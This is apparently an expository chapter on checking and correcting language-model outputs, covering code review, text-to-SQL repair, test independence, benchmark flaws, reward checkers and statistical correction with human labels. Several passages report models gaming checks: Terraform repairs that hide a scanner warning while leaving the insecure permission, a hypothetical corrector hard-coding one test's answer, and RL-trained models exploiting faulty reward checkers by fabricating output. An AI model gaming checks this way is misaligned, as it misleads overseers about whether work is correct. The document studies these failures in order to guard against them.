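Running the original also protects it from a reviewer that finds faults too easily. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 tasks. The models judged each program from the task description and the code alone. One prompt asked for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no.

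On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of correct programs when it answered only yes or no. It rejected 74.1% when it also had to explain its answer, and 87.9% when it had to explain and propose fixes. In all 15 combinations of model and problem set, models rejected more correct programs when asked for an explanation and fixes than when asked only for yes or no. Adding only the request for an explanation increased false rejections in eight combinations and reduced them in six.

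Nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct code claimed a logic error, often without a checkable example. Another 14% cited requirements that were not in the task. The models are no longer current, but the results are a reason to be careful with prompts that ask for reasons and fixes, even though it is useful to know where an error is.

Jin and Chen's remedy is a filter that uses the proposed fix as evidence. When a reviewer rejects a program and supplies a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o.

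| Original | Proposed fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept the original, since the fix changed nothing |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original, since the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the reviewer again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, keep the rejection |

With the fullest prompt, the filter cut the average share of correct programs that the models rejected from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. On two other problem sets, it cut the share from 54.8% to 16.3% and from 51.0% to 24.0%. In most cases, the models also accepted slightly more faulty programs, by at most 2.5 percentage points, because some faulty programs passed all the available tests.

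The comparison makes the filter look better than it is, because the filter used the benchmark's own tests and the reviewers had none. A team with tests that good could run them on the original output and skip the review. The proposed fix is most useful when there are few tests, because any input on which the original and the fix give different results is a good one to ask the client about.

### Checking old repairs against the database

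Liu, Yang and colleagues (*MIRA*, 2026) address errors that database messages don't reveal. They say that many wrong queries run normally, and that a corrector has to repair these "without corrupting correct ones" and without seeing the reference query. Their system, MIRA, uses confirmed corrections of earlier queries to the same database.

An old correction may contain changes that a new query doesn't need. In one example, the old correction to a query about customers removed duplicates, kept only customers with an order and kept only active customers. If the new query's only error is that it returns duplicates, copying the whole correction would also remove customers who belong in the answer.

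MIRA therefore splits each old correction into separate repairs. It undoes one group of related changes at a time, leaves the rest in place and compares the results. It then uses a model to judge, from the question and the facts in the database, whether that group fixed a real error. MIRA stores each repair that passes in a memory, with a description of the error and a database check that would reveal it.

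When a new query arrives, MIRA looks up similar repairs. It may use one only if the question calls for it and the new query shows the same error. The model can run one read-only query to look up a missing fact. In the example, the database contains both inactive customers and customers without orders. The other two repairs would therefore change the answer, so MIRA only removes the duplicates. It then keeps the original query unless the repaired one runs and returns a different result.

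With GPT-5 as the corrector, MIRA repaired 261 of 655 wrong queries and damaged 18 of 1,130 right ones, raising accuracy from 63.3% to 76.9%. At those rates, MIRA would damage as many queries as it repaired if the generator were right about 96% of the time. MAGIC, an earlier method that turns past corrections into general guidelines, repaired almost as many queries (247) but damaged 80.

The database check accounts for much of this difference in damage. On a subset of 371 queries, the full system made 42 repairs and damaged three queries. When a model chose old repairs by similarity alone, it made 40 repairs and damaged 14 queries.

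The 1,785 queries in these results come from about 600 questions, each answered by three text-to-SQL systems, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,785 separate questions would. A query counted as correct if it matched the reference on a single database. MIRA also needs a supply of confirmed corrections, and a model still decides whether to apply a repair, though it bases that decision on facts from the database.

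### ACTS-SQL on real log queries

In *ACTS-SQL*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2026) built a corrector for a ByteDance log-analysis service that has its own SQL-like query language. They tested it on real users' questions for which the correct queries were known. The table gives the accuracy and average time per question.

| Generator | No correction | Simple model critic | ACTS-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
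| GPT-5 | 36.77% (6 s) | 47.42% (27 s) | 53.61% (219 s) |
| o3 | 40.55% (18 s) | 51.89% (35 s) | 56.36% (277 s) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.68% (6 s) | 22.96% (13 s) | 23.85% (39 s) |
| XiYan-SQL | 13.40% (7 s) | 13.40% (16 s) | 13.75% (43 s) |

The paper's main result is a rise from 36.77% to 53.61% with GPT-5. The simple critic achieved almost two thirds of that gain in an eighth of the time. The two weaker generators hardly improved with either method. ACTS-SQL now runs in production, but these figures come from a saved set of questions, so they don't directly measure its effect on live users.

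ACTS-SQL plans its corrections as a tree, with a branch for each plausible reading of the question. One user asked for the three products with the highest monthly sales in 2022 in each category. A corrector that didn't branch treated this as a request for yearly totals and kept editing other parts of the query. ACTS-SQL treated "monthly sales" as ambiguous, tried both readings and backtracked when the yearly one didn't fit.

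The corrector can run queries and look at sample values from a column. Removing these tools lowered its accuracy on the PostgreSQL problems in a public SQL debugging benchmark from 58.70% to 39.84%, while restricting it to a single line of correction lowered accuracy to 45.81%.

Running the query for either reading of "monthly sales" returns a plausible list of products. The central model in ACTS-SQL decides which list answers the question. If it misreads the question in the same way as the generator, it can still accept the wrong query.

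### How many repair rounds to run

Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, measured how quickly extra repair rounds stop helping when each failed run gives the model new feedback. They tested six setups for writing code, writing tests and translating code between languages, each with three low-cost models and up to ten rounds. The table shows the average percentage increase in completed tasks over the previous round.

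| Setup | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, plain chat | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Writing tests, CASCADE | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Writing code, INTERVENOR | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Writing code, OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
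| Writing code, OpenCodeInterpreter, tests only in the feedback | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Translating code, LDB | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Most of the gain came in the first three or four rounds. Piao and colleagues likewise found that, on BIRD, the first correction helped most. A limit of three or four rounds is a sensible default, though the plain chat setup was still improving in round five.

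The two OpenCodeInterpreter rows show that a large gain from repair can be misleading. The setups differ mainly in when the model sees the tests. When the first prompt left them out, the model completed very few tasks at first, then improved greatly once the feedback showed what the tests required. Including the tests in the first prompt makes most of the repair unnecessary, but the model then sees the tests it will have to pass, so a team should hold some back for the final decision.

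Kiecker and colleagues ran each setup only once, and stronger models may need fewer rounds. The shape of the curve depended more on the setup than on the model, which suggests that better feedback helps more than extra rounds.

### Running outputs safely

A program run as a test can still delete database rows, send an email or overwrite a file. MIRA accepts only read-only queries, a simple safeguard for text-to-SQL. Other programs need a sandbox, which is an isolated environment with a copy of the data, no access to live systems, and limits on time and memory. The original and the correction should each start from a fresh copy of the data, because otherwise one run may change the result of the other.

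A sandbox can hide errors that appear only with the real data. ACTS-SQL, for example, finds syntax errors by running parts of a query on empty temporary tables. This is quick and harmless, but it can't show whether the query returns the right rows. A time limit is also an imperfect test, since a query that exceeds it may be correct but slow.

### Results that change from run to run

Some programs give different results on the same input because they depend on the date, random numbers or another service. If a team rejects a correction after one new failure, these chance failures will make it reject good corrections. For example, if 200 tests each fail by chance 1% of the time, at least one will fail in 87% of runs. The team can find the unstable tests by running the original program several times first. It can then set a fixed date and random seed, or leave those tests out of the decision.

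Comparing query results can reject a correct query. A database may return rows in any order unless the query specifies one, so the comparison should ignore order unless the question asks for a particular order. Some databases now let a query call a language model, for instance to select rows by meaning, and the results can then vary between runs. In *The Stochastic Shift*, comparing results on BigQuery, one such database, accepted only 36.0% of the correct queries.

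The generator's output also varies. Estévez and colleagues found that some models wrote different queries for the same question even with random word choice turned off. The team should therefore save and use the exact query it tested, since asking the model again may produce a different one.

### Empty and plausible results

An empty result may mean that a filter is wrong or that nothing matches. *SQLens* (2025) gives an example of a query that returned 0 when the right answer was 26. But if a client asks which March bookings were cancelled, and none were, an empty list is the right answer.

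Some correctors treat every empty result as a fault. *MCI-SQL* (2026) tells the model to adjust its query so that it returns valid results. This will fix some filters that are too strict, but it also gives the model a reason to remove a condition the user asked for. *ModularSQL* (2026) instead uses errors, empty results and an unusual number of duplicates only as triggers for a closer look, and notes that an empty result can be legitimate.

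A plausible result, such as the booking code's 4, is harder to catch because nothing prompts a closer look. Only a known answer would show that it is wrong, and live systems usually have none. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that new user questions arrive without a reference query, and that writing one for each would take a lot of work.

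## When the tests repeat the generator's mistake

Suppose nobody asks the client how to count the days in a booking. The generator writes the booking code, and a model then reads that code and writes a test. The test checks that a booking from 1 to 5 March lasts 4 days, and the program passes. A corrector then changes the code to add one to the result, giving the 5 days that are right for this client, and the corrected program fails the test.

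| Source of the expected result | Expected | Original returns 4 | Correction returns 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that read the code | 4 | pass | fail |
| The client | 5 | fail | pass |

The acceptance rule rejects any correction that fails a test the original passed, so the team would discard the right program and keep the wrong one. Running the two programs gives an external signal, since it shows that they return 4 and 5, but the expected result is not external because it came from a model.

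A model that writes tests can get the expected result wrong by copying what the code does or by misreading the request in the same way the generator did. Hiding the code from the model prevents only the copying.

### Tests written after the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much harm the copying does. They used three sets of Python problems and five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model wrote ten programs per problem. The researchers kept only programs that ran normally but gave wrong results, and dropped any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. If several were left for a problem, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

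The models then wrote tests for these faulty programs. A set of tests detected a fault if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one.

Tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone. The detection rate was higher in the fresh session for all five models, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

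A second comparison used a fresh session each time and changed only the contents of the prompt. Adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Then removing the description, leaving only the code, lowered it by a further 1.9 points, a difference that was not significant for any model.

Asking for more reasoning didn't help. Konstantinou and colleagues had the model summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question and revise its own tests. When the model could see the code, the fault detection rate for all three methods averaged 13 to 16 points lower than for tests written from the description alone.

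The number of tests doesn't explain the gap either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it questioned its own tests and 4,374 when it worked from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, was about 95% or higher for every method that included the description.

How often the tests reached the fault is a better clue. Tests written from the description often reached it less frequently than the others, yet they detected more faults. Many of the tests written with the code in view must therefore have used an input that made the program go wrong, but failed to report the fault properly. Wrong expected results are the most likely cause, though Konstantinou and colleagues did not check them directly.

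The better method still missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers deliberately kept programs with the faults that were hardest to detect. They would have excluded the booking error, because it makes nearly every test fail. Most of the models were also small or cheap. The difference between 14% and 25% is therefore more informative than either number alone.

Vague descriptions harmed the tests less than faulty code did. On one of the problem sets, the researchers weakened the descriptions in three ways, and tests written from these still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written with the code in view. But the weakened descriptions must still have contained enough information to write useful tests. If the client's request says only "count the days", a model in a fresh session will have to guess what that means and may well arrive at 4.

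### Repairing right programs to fit wrong tests

Wrong tests do more harm when a model uses them to revise its code. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models, all now old, write a program and ten tests for each problem. The models wrote the tests from the problem description, so most errors in the tests probably came from misreading the problem or miscalculating, not from copying mistakes in the code.

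On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, 85% to 90% of the expected results were correct, but only 45% to 59% of the ten-test sets were entirely correct. GPT-4o had the highest share of entirely correct sets, 59%, and 89.8% of its individual expected results were correct. If its errors had been independent, only about 34% of its sets would have been free of them. Its errors were therefore concentrated in certain problems, as one would expect if the model consistently misread those problems.

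A single wrong test can make a correct program fail. About 38% of GPT-4o's correct programs failed at least one test that GPT-4o had written. Most of its programs were correct, so correct programs made up 77% of those that failed.

All four models lost accuracy on HumanEval when they revised the programs that failed. On a version with stricter scoring, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 79.3% after two rounds in which it saw the details of each failure. The same procedure with the benchmark's own tests raised its accuracy to 94.5%.

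On harder contest problems, more of the programs were wrong, so a failed test was more likely to reflect a real error. GPT-4o's accuracy on these problems rose from 46.0% to 49.3% after one round in which it was told only that its program had failed. The other three models did not improve.

Chen and colleagues also tried removing the expected results. The model saw a test input and the values of the program's variables at each step, and had to judge whether anything was wrong. On the contest problems, all four models gained, by at most 1.6 points. Results on the easier problems were mixed, and one model lost 3.7 points in the first round on the stricter version of HumanEval. Still, this method avoided most of the damage. If nobody can confirm an expected result, it may be better to show the corrector what the program did without it.

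### What a specification adds

A specification states what a program should do, including in unusual cases. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) tested how much it helps to give one to the model that writes the tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three programs per task for eight small tasks, working from a short request. Of the 48 programs, 30 were faulty.

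Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the tests under two conditions. In one, it saw only the short request and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other, it also saw the specification as a list of rules and wrote one test per rule. Both conditions had the same number of tests. A separate set of handwritten tests, hidden from every model, determined whether the final programs were correct.

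| What the test writer received | Faulty programs detected (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Request only | 0 |
| Request only, twice as many tests | 3 |
| Request and an instruction to plan the tests first | 2 |
| Request and an instruction to test edge cases | 18 |
| Specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| Specification as a list of rules | 30 |

Most of the improvement came from the content of the specification, and splitting it into rules added a little. When the tests came from the full list of rules, all 48 programs were correct after one round of repair, compared with 60% when the tests came from the request and the edge-case instruction.

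The specification also reduced false alarms. On three trickier tasks, tests written without it rejected correct programs in 33% of checks, while tests written with it rejected none. One task was to convert positive whole numbers into spreadsheet column names. All three test sets written without the specification tested zero, which the rules didn't cover, and required an error message that the correct program didn't give. When Haeri and Ghelichi used functions from Python's standard library to define correct behavior, tests written without a specification rejected correct code 68% of the time.

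These false expectations also misdirected repairs. One function had to write a duration in hours, minutes and seconds, omitting any unit that was zero. Without that rule, the test writer expected "1h 0m 0s" where the right answer was "1h". The repair loop then pushed the programs towards the wrong format, and none of them ended up correct.

A list of the unusual cases predictably helps a model test them, and most of the tasks were small ones that the researchers had designed to include such cases. On eight tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm, the models made no errors, so there was nothing to detect. The more useful result is that neither extra tests nor a better prompt could replace the missing information. Rules that a model worked out from the request alone recovered only part of the benefit, because they mostly omitted the same cases as the request.

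The specification can be wrong too. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs, the number of faulty programs caught fell from 30 to 6, but the remaining tests were accurate. When they added a wrong rule that endorsed the fault, the tests still caught all 30, but 15 of 87 tests now had wrong expected results. Their conclusion that neither problem stays hidden is too optimistic, because the right rule was still on the list next to the wrong one. If the only rule about length were "subtract the first date from the last", every test would agree with the booking code.

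### Accurate tests that miss the fault

Tests written from a detailed specification, with accurate expected results, can still miss a fault if they don't include the right inputs. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 165 open-source command-line programs. For each program, an agent had to write a full set of tests from a specification, typically over 5,000 words long, without seeing the program itself.

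The researchers measured the tests with seeded faults, which are errors planted in a working program. They made about 74 faulty versions of each program, each breaking one requirement. They counted only tests that passed on the original program, and considered a fault caught if at least one of those tests failed on the faulty version.

| Agent's model | Faults caught (%) | Tests that pass on the original (%) |
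|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5 | 96.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7 | 94.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3 | 74.1 |

Tests usually missed a fault because they lacked the input that would expose it, not because they expected the wrong result. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol could run the original program. This raised its share of valid tests to 98.4%, but it caught only 38.1% of the faults, almost the same as without that access. One specification said that a search command accepts several files, and the faulty version ignored the second. Opus tested the command with two files and caught the fault, while Sol tested it with one and missed it.

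The same models were much better at writing programs than at testing them. Programs that Opus wrote from the same specifications passed 91.8% of the benchmark's reference tests, which a coding agent had built from each project's own tests and the program's observed behaviour.

Pooling tests from different models helped only a little. Opus, Sol and Gemini together caught 59% of the faults, five points more than Opus alone. If they had missed faults independently, they would have caught about 82%. As with models' errors, the overlap in missed faults is at least partly because some faults are harder to catch than others.

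The seeded faults were unusually narrow, and 73% were each caught by only one reference test, so the agents might catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. But the specifications were much more detailed than those most teams have. When Sol worked from the developers' own documentation for 30 of the programs, it caught 4.0% of the faults, down from 25.5% with the full specifications.

### Passing the check without fixing the problem

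A corrector can also make a test pass without fixing the underlying error. If the only test uses the booking from 1 to 5 March, it could add a line that returns 5 for those two dates and leave every other booking wrong.

*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) looked for this in repairs to Terraform files, which describe the servers, networks and permissions of a cloud system. A scanner called Checkov flags insecure settings in these files. Three older models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) made 96 repairs each. For each repair, the model received a file and one of Checkov's warnings, and had to fix the problem with as small a change as possible.

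Gemini's repairs removed the warning in 83.3% of cases, but only 39.6% of the repaired files produced a usable deployment plan. Where the researchers could compare the plans before and after a repair, people judged whether the security problem was gone. All 23 of Gemini's repairs to planted defects fixed the problem, but ten of its 14 repairs to files from real projects removed the warning and left the problem in place. Alsaid and colleagues call these "deceptive fixes", though the term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. GPT-4o had nine out of 14 and Claude had eight.

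Nine of Gemini's ten cases involved the same check. Alsaid and colleagues describe it as a check for permissions that use a wildcard character to apply to every resource. Gemini moved the wildcard to a part of the file that the scanner didn't cover, so the warning disappeared but the permission remained. However, Checkov's public list gives the identifier they cite, CKV2_AWS_11, to a check for network flow logs, so their account of these cases needs confirming.

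The rate of deceptive fixes is also very uncertain. When the researchers added supporting files so that more of the real projects would run, they found none among the 31 repairs they judged. The study still shows what to look for in a repair that passes its check.

### Tests written by people

Tests that people write are independent of the models, but they can still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, and it scores a model's fix with tests from the original developers' fix. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers vetted the set, with three reviewing each problem. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems had errors and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

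OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the report didn't describe. For example, one report described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

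The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that its o3 model often failed. But the audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed, which is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate.

Tests written by people can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to the same benchmark and reran 11,041 fixes that had passed the original ones. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). In one problem, a password had to be converted to text before use, but the original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 wrong fixes passed. A language model wrote the stronger tests, so some of the rejections may be mistakes.

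Switching to a newer benchmark did not solve the problem. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI later withdrew its endorsement. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited 100 random problems from the benchmark and found that the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. One task was to let users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one.

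As with reference queries, a failed test is a reason to examine both the program and the test.

### Tests as a training signal

Developers also use tests to train models, including correctors. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same request and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The strength of the push on answer i is its advantage:

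Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model writes eight booking programs. Six subtract the dates and return 4, and two return the correct answer, 5, but the test passes only programs that return 4. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each wrong program gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each right one gets −1.73, so training teaches the model to subtract the dates every time.

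Random errors in the checker would partly cancel out over many answers. But errors on answers to the same request tend to occur together, as Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found with 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. All the answers came from a small Qwen model, and simple rule-based programs checked them. The correlation between checking errors within a group was 0.53. By the formula for correlated votes, eight answers with that correlation carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones:

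8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

One likely reason is that answers to the same problem usually take the same form. If a checker can't read a square root, it may reject every correct answer that contains one. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

Xin argues that adding more checkers would not help. That seems right if they all have the same weakness, but a checker that can read square roots should catch the others' errors on them. The correlation also reflects difficulty, since some problems are harder to check than others. The study did not use its human labels to calculate the correlation, so it is unclear how well the correlation separates the checker's errors from the model's. Xin did not train a model on these rewards.

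In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using deliberately faulty checkers. Random errors by the checker slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. A checker that consistently rejected correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the models learned to use another format.

Checkers that consistently accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, by about step 50 nearly all wrong answers earned a reward, and the models stopped improving. Another checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic properly, but levelled off below their potential. When the word was "python", they wrote code, made up its output, and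 ended with almost no right answers.

These outcomes depended on which behaviour the checker's errors rewarded and how easily the model could learn it. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict them. The booking test is a particularly bad case because it accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one. A model that correctly answers 5 can't pass by changing the format, because the test's expected value is 4.

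### Making the tests more independent

The easiest precaution is to write the tests in a fresh session, from the request and the specification, without showing the model the code. This prevents copying and takes no more work than writing them in the original conversation. It is best to write them before any code exists, when there is nothing to copy. Using a model from another family may also help, since it might misread the request differently. But any model can still guess wrong when the request is ambiguous, so good tests also require a clear specification.

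Examples from the client remove that dependence on a model's guess. A model can propose the inputs, so the client only has to say what each result should be. The most useful inputs are ones where two reasonable readings of the request give different results, such as the booking from 1 to 5 March. The team should ask "How many days is this?" without suggesting an answer, because a client who sees a proposed 4 may approve it without counting.

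The corrector should not see all of these examples. If the client supplies eight, the team might show the corrector three and keep five for the final decision. A program that returns 5 only for 1 to 5 March would pass the visible example and fail the others. If the team sends the corrector details of a failure on a withheld example, the team needs a new example to replace it. For the same reason, the team should keep the tests where the corrector can't edit them.

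The team can then seed faults to measure how much the tests catch. It takes a program that passes the client's examples, plants one fault at a time and runs the tests on each version. For the booking program, one version could ignore leap years, another could charge for cancelled bookings, and a third could count only the first day. Each fault the tests miss shows which kind of input is missing. If the tests catch 18 of 20 faults, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar faults they would catch is about 70% to 97%.

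The choice of faults affects the score. TestSuiteBench based its faults on the requirements so that they covered the whole specification. It also instructed the agent that planted the faults to change the program's logic. Without that instruction, the agent sometimes made a fault that appeared only with the exact values in an existing test, such as three particular website names. Such faults reveal little about how well the tests would catch real errors. If the team has a record of errors that reached users, it should include those as well.

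Seeded faults cannot show that the expected results are right. Suppose a booking lasts 5 days, but everyone involved believes it lasts 4. The team will plant its faults in a program that returns 4. One of those faults might add a day, which would correct the program, but the test would fail and the team would count this as a success. The team therefore needs the client's examples before it seeds any faults.

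## Correcting bias where nothing can be run

Nobody can run a summary, a rating or a piece of advice, as they could run code, to see whether it is right. The external signal has to come from people who judge the output or from records of what happened, such as whether a guest cancelled as the model predicted. Both are usually scarce. A hotel group with 10,000 chatbot answers to check may be able to pay people to read only 400 of them. A model can rate all 10,000 cheaply, but if it is consistently too lenient, having it rate more answers won't remove that bias.

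### Correcting an average with a few hundred labels

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to measure the model's bias, then subtracts that bias from the model's average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), though for a simple average it is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey sampling.

estimate = model's average over all items + average of (human label − model label) over the labelled items

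Suppose the model rates 78% of the 10,000 answers acceptable. The team picks 400 at random and has people label them.

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 272 | 48 | 320 |
| Model rejects | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

On these 400 answers, the model accepts 80% and people accept 70%, so the model is 10 points too lenient. The model accepts 78% of answers overall, so the corrected estimate is 78 − 10 = 68%. This is slightly below the 70% that people accepted in the sample. The model accepted more of the sample than of the full set, so the sample was probably a little better than the rest.

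The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²_d / n + σ²_f / N)

Here σ²_d is the variance of the difference between the two labels, σ²_f is the variance of the model's labels, n is 400 and N is 10,000. The labels differ on 56 of the 400 answers, so σ²_d is 56/400 − 0.10² = 0.13. With σ²_f = 0.78 × 0.22 ≈ 0.17, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.13/400 + 0.17/10,000) ≈ 0.036

or about 3.6 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of 4.5 points, and it would take about 610 of them to match the corrected estimate. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the first term, so only more human labels would reduce it much.

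A later version, PPI++, gives the model's labels a weight λ:

estimate = people's average + λ × (model's average over all items − model's average over the labelled items)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. The best λ here is about 0.72, which gives an estimate of 68.6% with a margin of 3.4 points.

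### An average does not show which answers are wrong

People rejected 48 of the 320 answers that the model accepted, or 15%. At that rate, about 1,170 of the 7,800 accepted answers are wrong. A team can judge from this estimate whether a corrector is good enough to use, but can't correct the wrong answers with it because it doesn't identify them.

An overall figure can also be accurate even when its parts contain large errors, as in Qi and colleagues' voter study. Correcting the overall vote share there would not have fixed the errors for each group. A team that cares about particular groups or types of error needs a labelled sample from each.

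The 48 wrongly accepted answers are still useful. If 30 of them misstate the same cancellation rule, the team can train a residual corrector on that systematic error or change the reviewer's prompt. The team then needs new labels to measure the result. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even informally changing a prompt after looking at the labelled items makes the model seem more accurate than it is.

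### Random samples and changing inputs

The labelled answers have to be a random sample of the answers the team wants to measure. Answers that drew complaints are not a random sample, because guests mostly complain about mistakes they notice. The team should also fix the number of labels in advance. According to *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee if people keep adding labels until the result looks precise enough.

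The correction can also fail when the generator's accuracy changes. In the example, the reviewer accepts 97% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. Suppose the generator gets worse and only half its answers are good. At those same rates, the reviewer accepts 68.6% of all answers. Subtracting last month's correction of 10 points gives 58.6%, which is 8.6 points too high, because there are now more bad answers for the reviewer to accept.

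Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older formula that avoids this problem:

share of good answers = (share accepted − false-acceptance rate) / (acceptance rate for good answers − false-acceptance rate)

For the worse generator, this gives (0.686 − 0.40) / (0.971 − 0.40) = 0.50, which is correct, but the correction widens the interval. Applied to the original 10,000 answers, the formula gives 66.5% with a margin of about 5.8 points, which is wider than the margin from the 400 human labels alone.

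The formula also assumes that the reviewer's two acceptance rates stay the same when the generator changes, and they may not. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The formula with one shared set of acceptance rates put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did much better with Qwen's, so no single set of rates fitted both models. Dividing by the shared denominator made the misleading raw gap 2.6 times as large. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right, but its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times the true gap.

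A team comparing outputs before and after correction faces the same risk. If the reviewer and the corrector are related models, the reviewer may be more lenient towards the corrected text. The team should have people label a sample of each version without telling them which is which.

### Results for model judges and annotators

Arawjo gives the clearest demonstration of the method's value, using 860 essays by students learning English. Trained raters had scored all the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between the four essay topics (p = 0.47). Six models from different developers then graded the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. The averages agreed fairly well with the human scores (a weighted kappa of 0.66, conventionally called "substantial" agreement). Yet a standard test on the models' scores showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). The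 models as a group overrated essays on one topic, and averaging their scores hadn't removed that bias. After correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

High agreement does little to prevent false findings. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of a false finding was highest when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small consistent bias becomes statistically significant when a judge makes little random error.

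In the essay test, the 30 human labels per topic were worth about 47. The general formula for this effective number is

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 human labels per condition and using a model only if ρ² is at least 0.4, at which point the labels are worth about 1.5 times their number. Below 0.2, the model adds too little to be worth the trouble. In the chatbot example ρ² is 0.43, so the reviewer is only just good enough.

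*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that in small samples PPI++ can be less accurate than the human labels alone, because it has to estimate the weight λ from those same labels. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.05 for 400. Its confidence intervals can also be too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 87% of the time. Splitting the labels in half, and using each half to set the weight for the other, largely avoided this.

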